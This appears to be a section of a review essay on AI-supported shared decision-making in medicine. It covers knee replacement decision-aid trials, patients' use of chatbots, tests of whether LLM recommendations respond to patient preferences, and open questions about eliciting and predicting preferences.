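The most direct tests of an aid that combines a patient's preferences with AI predictions come from a clinic in Austin, Texas. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) studied 129 patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 201 patients.

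The aid had three parts. The first taught patients about the disease and its treatments. The second was a questionnaire on how much lasting pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. The third used a model trained on more than 700,000 knee replacements to estimate each patient's chances of improvement and of complications after surgery. The patient and surgeon received a report with the predictions and a summary of the patient's answers, which they then discussed. The model's listed inputs did not include the patient's preferences, so the patient and surgeon had to judge in that discussion how well a treatment fit those preferences.

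The comparison group received only the educational part.

| Measure | 2021: full aid | 2021: education only | 2025: full aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process score, out of 100 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Patients giving less than the top score for shared decision-making | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Consultation, in minutes | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

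The decision process score is based on patients' reports of whether the clinician offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of the options and asked what they wanted. It was significantly higher with the full aid in both trials. Patients' separate ratings of shared decision-making (CollaboRATE) were also higher with the aid in 2021, but in the larger trial the difference could be due to chance. The aid probably improved patients' experience of making the decision, but the evidence that they shared more in it is mixed.

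The two surgeons knew which patients had the full aid and may have involved them more for that reason. The trials also added the preference questions and the predictions together, so they can't show which part helped. Two of the researchers helped develop the tool. They report no personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells it.

In the second trial, 91% of patients with the full aid received the treatment they had chosen, compared with 76% of the others. This differs from value concordance, because a patient would still count as a match if the aid had led him to choose surgery that didn't suit his priorities and he then had the operation.

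The aid's design could have favoured surgery. It gave personal predictions only for knee replacement, and its preference scales ran from "non-surgical management" to "surgical management". A patient who wanted lasting pain relief but hoped to get it through exercise had no obvious place on the scale. Surgery rates did not differ significantly in either trial. But when the raw counts from both trials are added together, 41 of 170 patients with the full aid had a knee replacement, compared with 22 of 160 without it. A gap at least this large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. The patients may have wanted the extra operations, but the trials' data cannot establish this.

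In the second trial, patients in the full-aid group also had much better knees after six to nine months, with an average score of 69.5 out of 100, compared with 47.0 in the other group. Different treatment choices can't explain most of this 22.5-point difference. Only about 10 more patients in 100 had surgery, so even if each of them gained 60 points, the group average would rise by 6. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients were more engaged and followed their treatment plans better. Because the difference is so large, it needs confirmation at another clinic.

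### Chatbots and language models

Some patients use general LLMs as decision aids. The diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed people who already used LLMs for their health. They used them to compare treatments and to discuss plans with their clinicians on more equal terms. One described how an LLM had explained the pros and cons of three surgical options. In the radiation oncology survey *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (2026), only 16.5% of patients were convinced that LLMs provide all the information needed for shared decisions.

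Giving patients a chatbot does not seem to be enough. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse or urinary problems to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict was the same in all three groups, immediately and three months later, but it was low to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Patients asked the chatbot their own questions, and it was not set up to find out what they valued. Its answers were written at a US 11th- to 12th-grade reading level.

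A chatbot designed for one decision looked more promising in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, a pilot trial about testing for inherited cancer risk. Decisional conflict averaged 33 out of 100 with the chatbot and 53 without it. But knowledge scores afterwards were almost the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10, so patients may have felt surer without knowing more. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and it concerned a decision about testing rather than treatment.

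If a clinician tells an LLM what the patient wants, the advice should change where the preference is relevant. Basu tested this with four LLMs and two written cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology. Each case included either no stated preference or one of twelve, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

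| Model | Rating with no preference stated | Average shift, as share of the 4-point maximum | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 63% |

All four models mentioned the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. (Basu also gives this as 3% to 7% of the maximum shift, but that figure was apparently divided by four twice.) A urologist who reads "given this patient's wish to avoid side effects" in a model's answer can't assume the wish affected the recommendation, but could check by asking the model again with the opposite preference.

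It is less clear that the shifts were too small, because a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative, and some advice shouldn't depend on preferences. For example, the cardiology patient had chest discomfort, which needs investigation whatever the patient thinks about side effects. Nobody independently checked the models' ratings of themselves. The results are also weak evidence about which model is best, since there were only two cases and one run of each.

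Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values. Having it list those values first did not help, and having it score every option against them raised the number of shifts in the expected direction only from four out of eight to five.

### Conditional plans and a fibroid algorithm

The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested gives conditional strategies, which set out what to do depending on how a key fact turns out. In one example, a 68-year-old's cancer had possibly come back after surgery, and the patient also had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen. The system ranked cautious radiotherapy first. If tests supported local treatment, the plan was to go ahead. If they didn't, the plan switched to gentler palliative or supportive care. If the results were unclear, the plan was to keep to the more conservative course and reassess later.

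This format could accommodate preferences well. For the man with prostate cancer, a plan might read: "If living with an untreated cancer would trouble him more than the risk of leakage, discuss surgery or radiotherapy. If not, start surveillance, and ask again if the cancer grows." The urologist would then have to ask the man which would trouble him more before following the plan.

Wang and colleagues list patient goals among the facts that can change a plan. But in the lung cancer example, the unresolved questions were all medical, such as whether the cancer had returned and whether the lungs could tolerate treatment. The main dilemma was whether a chance of controlling the tumour justified the risk of permanent lung damage, which depends partly on what the patient thinks. No patients were consulted in the evaluation, which used written case records.

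Psilopatis, Lotz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence‐based recommendations in uterine fibroid therapy*, asked patients for their opinions. Fibroids are benign growths in the womb, and treatment ranges from watchful waiting to removing the womb. Germany had no national guideline for choosing among these treatments. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 extracts from medical literature and had it write a treatment algorithm. The algorithm suggests first-line and second-line treatments based on the patient's symptoms, fibroids, medical history and wishes.

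Forty gynaecologists and 45 patients with fibroids completed questionnaires about the tool. Half of the gynaecologists thought it would improve outcomes, and 15 said they were likely to use it. Among the patients, 29 thought it could help them understand the options and choose in line with their preferences. But only 44% of the patients found it easy to understand, compared with 74% of the gynaecologists. None of the few patients who knew little about fibroids thought it would help them understand the options and choose, though this group most needs an explanation.

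The article's title calls the study a clinical trial, but it had no comparison group. Patients rated the algorithm, but the researchers did not measure whether patients' wishes changed its recommendation or the treatment they received. Including "patient's wishes" as an input does not specify who asks about them or how.

### Unsettled, predicted and delegated preferences

These tools are designed as if patients already have preferences to report. The man with prostate cancer may have no preference about leakage until he discusses it, so asking him about it can influence his answer. Developers can reduce this problem by treating his first answer as provisional and asking again after he has talked to the urologist. The tool should also accept "I don't know" as an answer. Jayakumar and colleagues cite studies in which about one patient in five was still unsure which treatment they preferred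 after using a decision aid.

A model could guess the patient's preference instead. Basu mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues for a personalised patient preference predictor. The idea is most attractive when a patient is unconscious and nobody knows what they would have wanted, because the doctor has to guess anyway. Research on such predictors has rarely addressed shared decision-making. Giorgetti and colleagues found no publications on them in their review, though they did not search for the term.

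The argument for predicting a patient's preferences is much weaker if he can state them himself, because even a correct prediction gives him no say in the decision. Showing him the prediction first, for example as "men like you usually prefer surgery", might influence his answer. It would be safer to compare the prediction with his answer afterwards and discuss any surprising difference with him.

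Numerical weights can look more exact than the preferences behind them. If the man says he would need "one extra survivor, or maybe three", his weight lies anywhere between 0.909 and 0.968, and either treatment could rank first. Software that averaged his answers and displayed "w = 0.94, surgery recommended" would hide his uncertainty. It could instead calculate the ranking across the whole range and report that his answers don't settle the choice, so that he and the urologist could discuss what would settle it.

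Some patients want their doctor to decide. Giorgetti and colleagues describe "benevolent coaching", in which patients seek firm but compassionate guidance and doctors can support them without disempowering them. A tool that forced such a patient to complete trade-off questions would ignore his preference to let his doctor decide. It could start with a question about how involved he wants to be. But a urologist who decides for him still needs to know whether he cares more about leakage or about living with cancer, so a few simple questions remain useful. The fall in passive patients in the Cochrane review is not necessarily a benefit for everyone, since some patients may be passive by choice.

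Asking also takes time, though less than clinicians may fear. In the Cochrane review, aids that patients used during the consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer on average. That is more than a quarter of the five and a half minutes available for each concern in the primary care visits that Braddock and colleagues recorded. Aids that patients used beforehand did not significantly change consultation length, but only five studies measured this. In the knee trials, patients completed the aid at the clinic just before they saw the surgeon, with a researcher there to help. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest sending it to patients earlier, which would give them more time to think. Patients who struggle with the questions would then need help from someone else.
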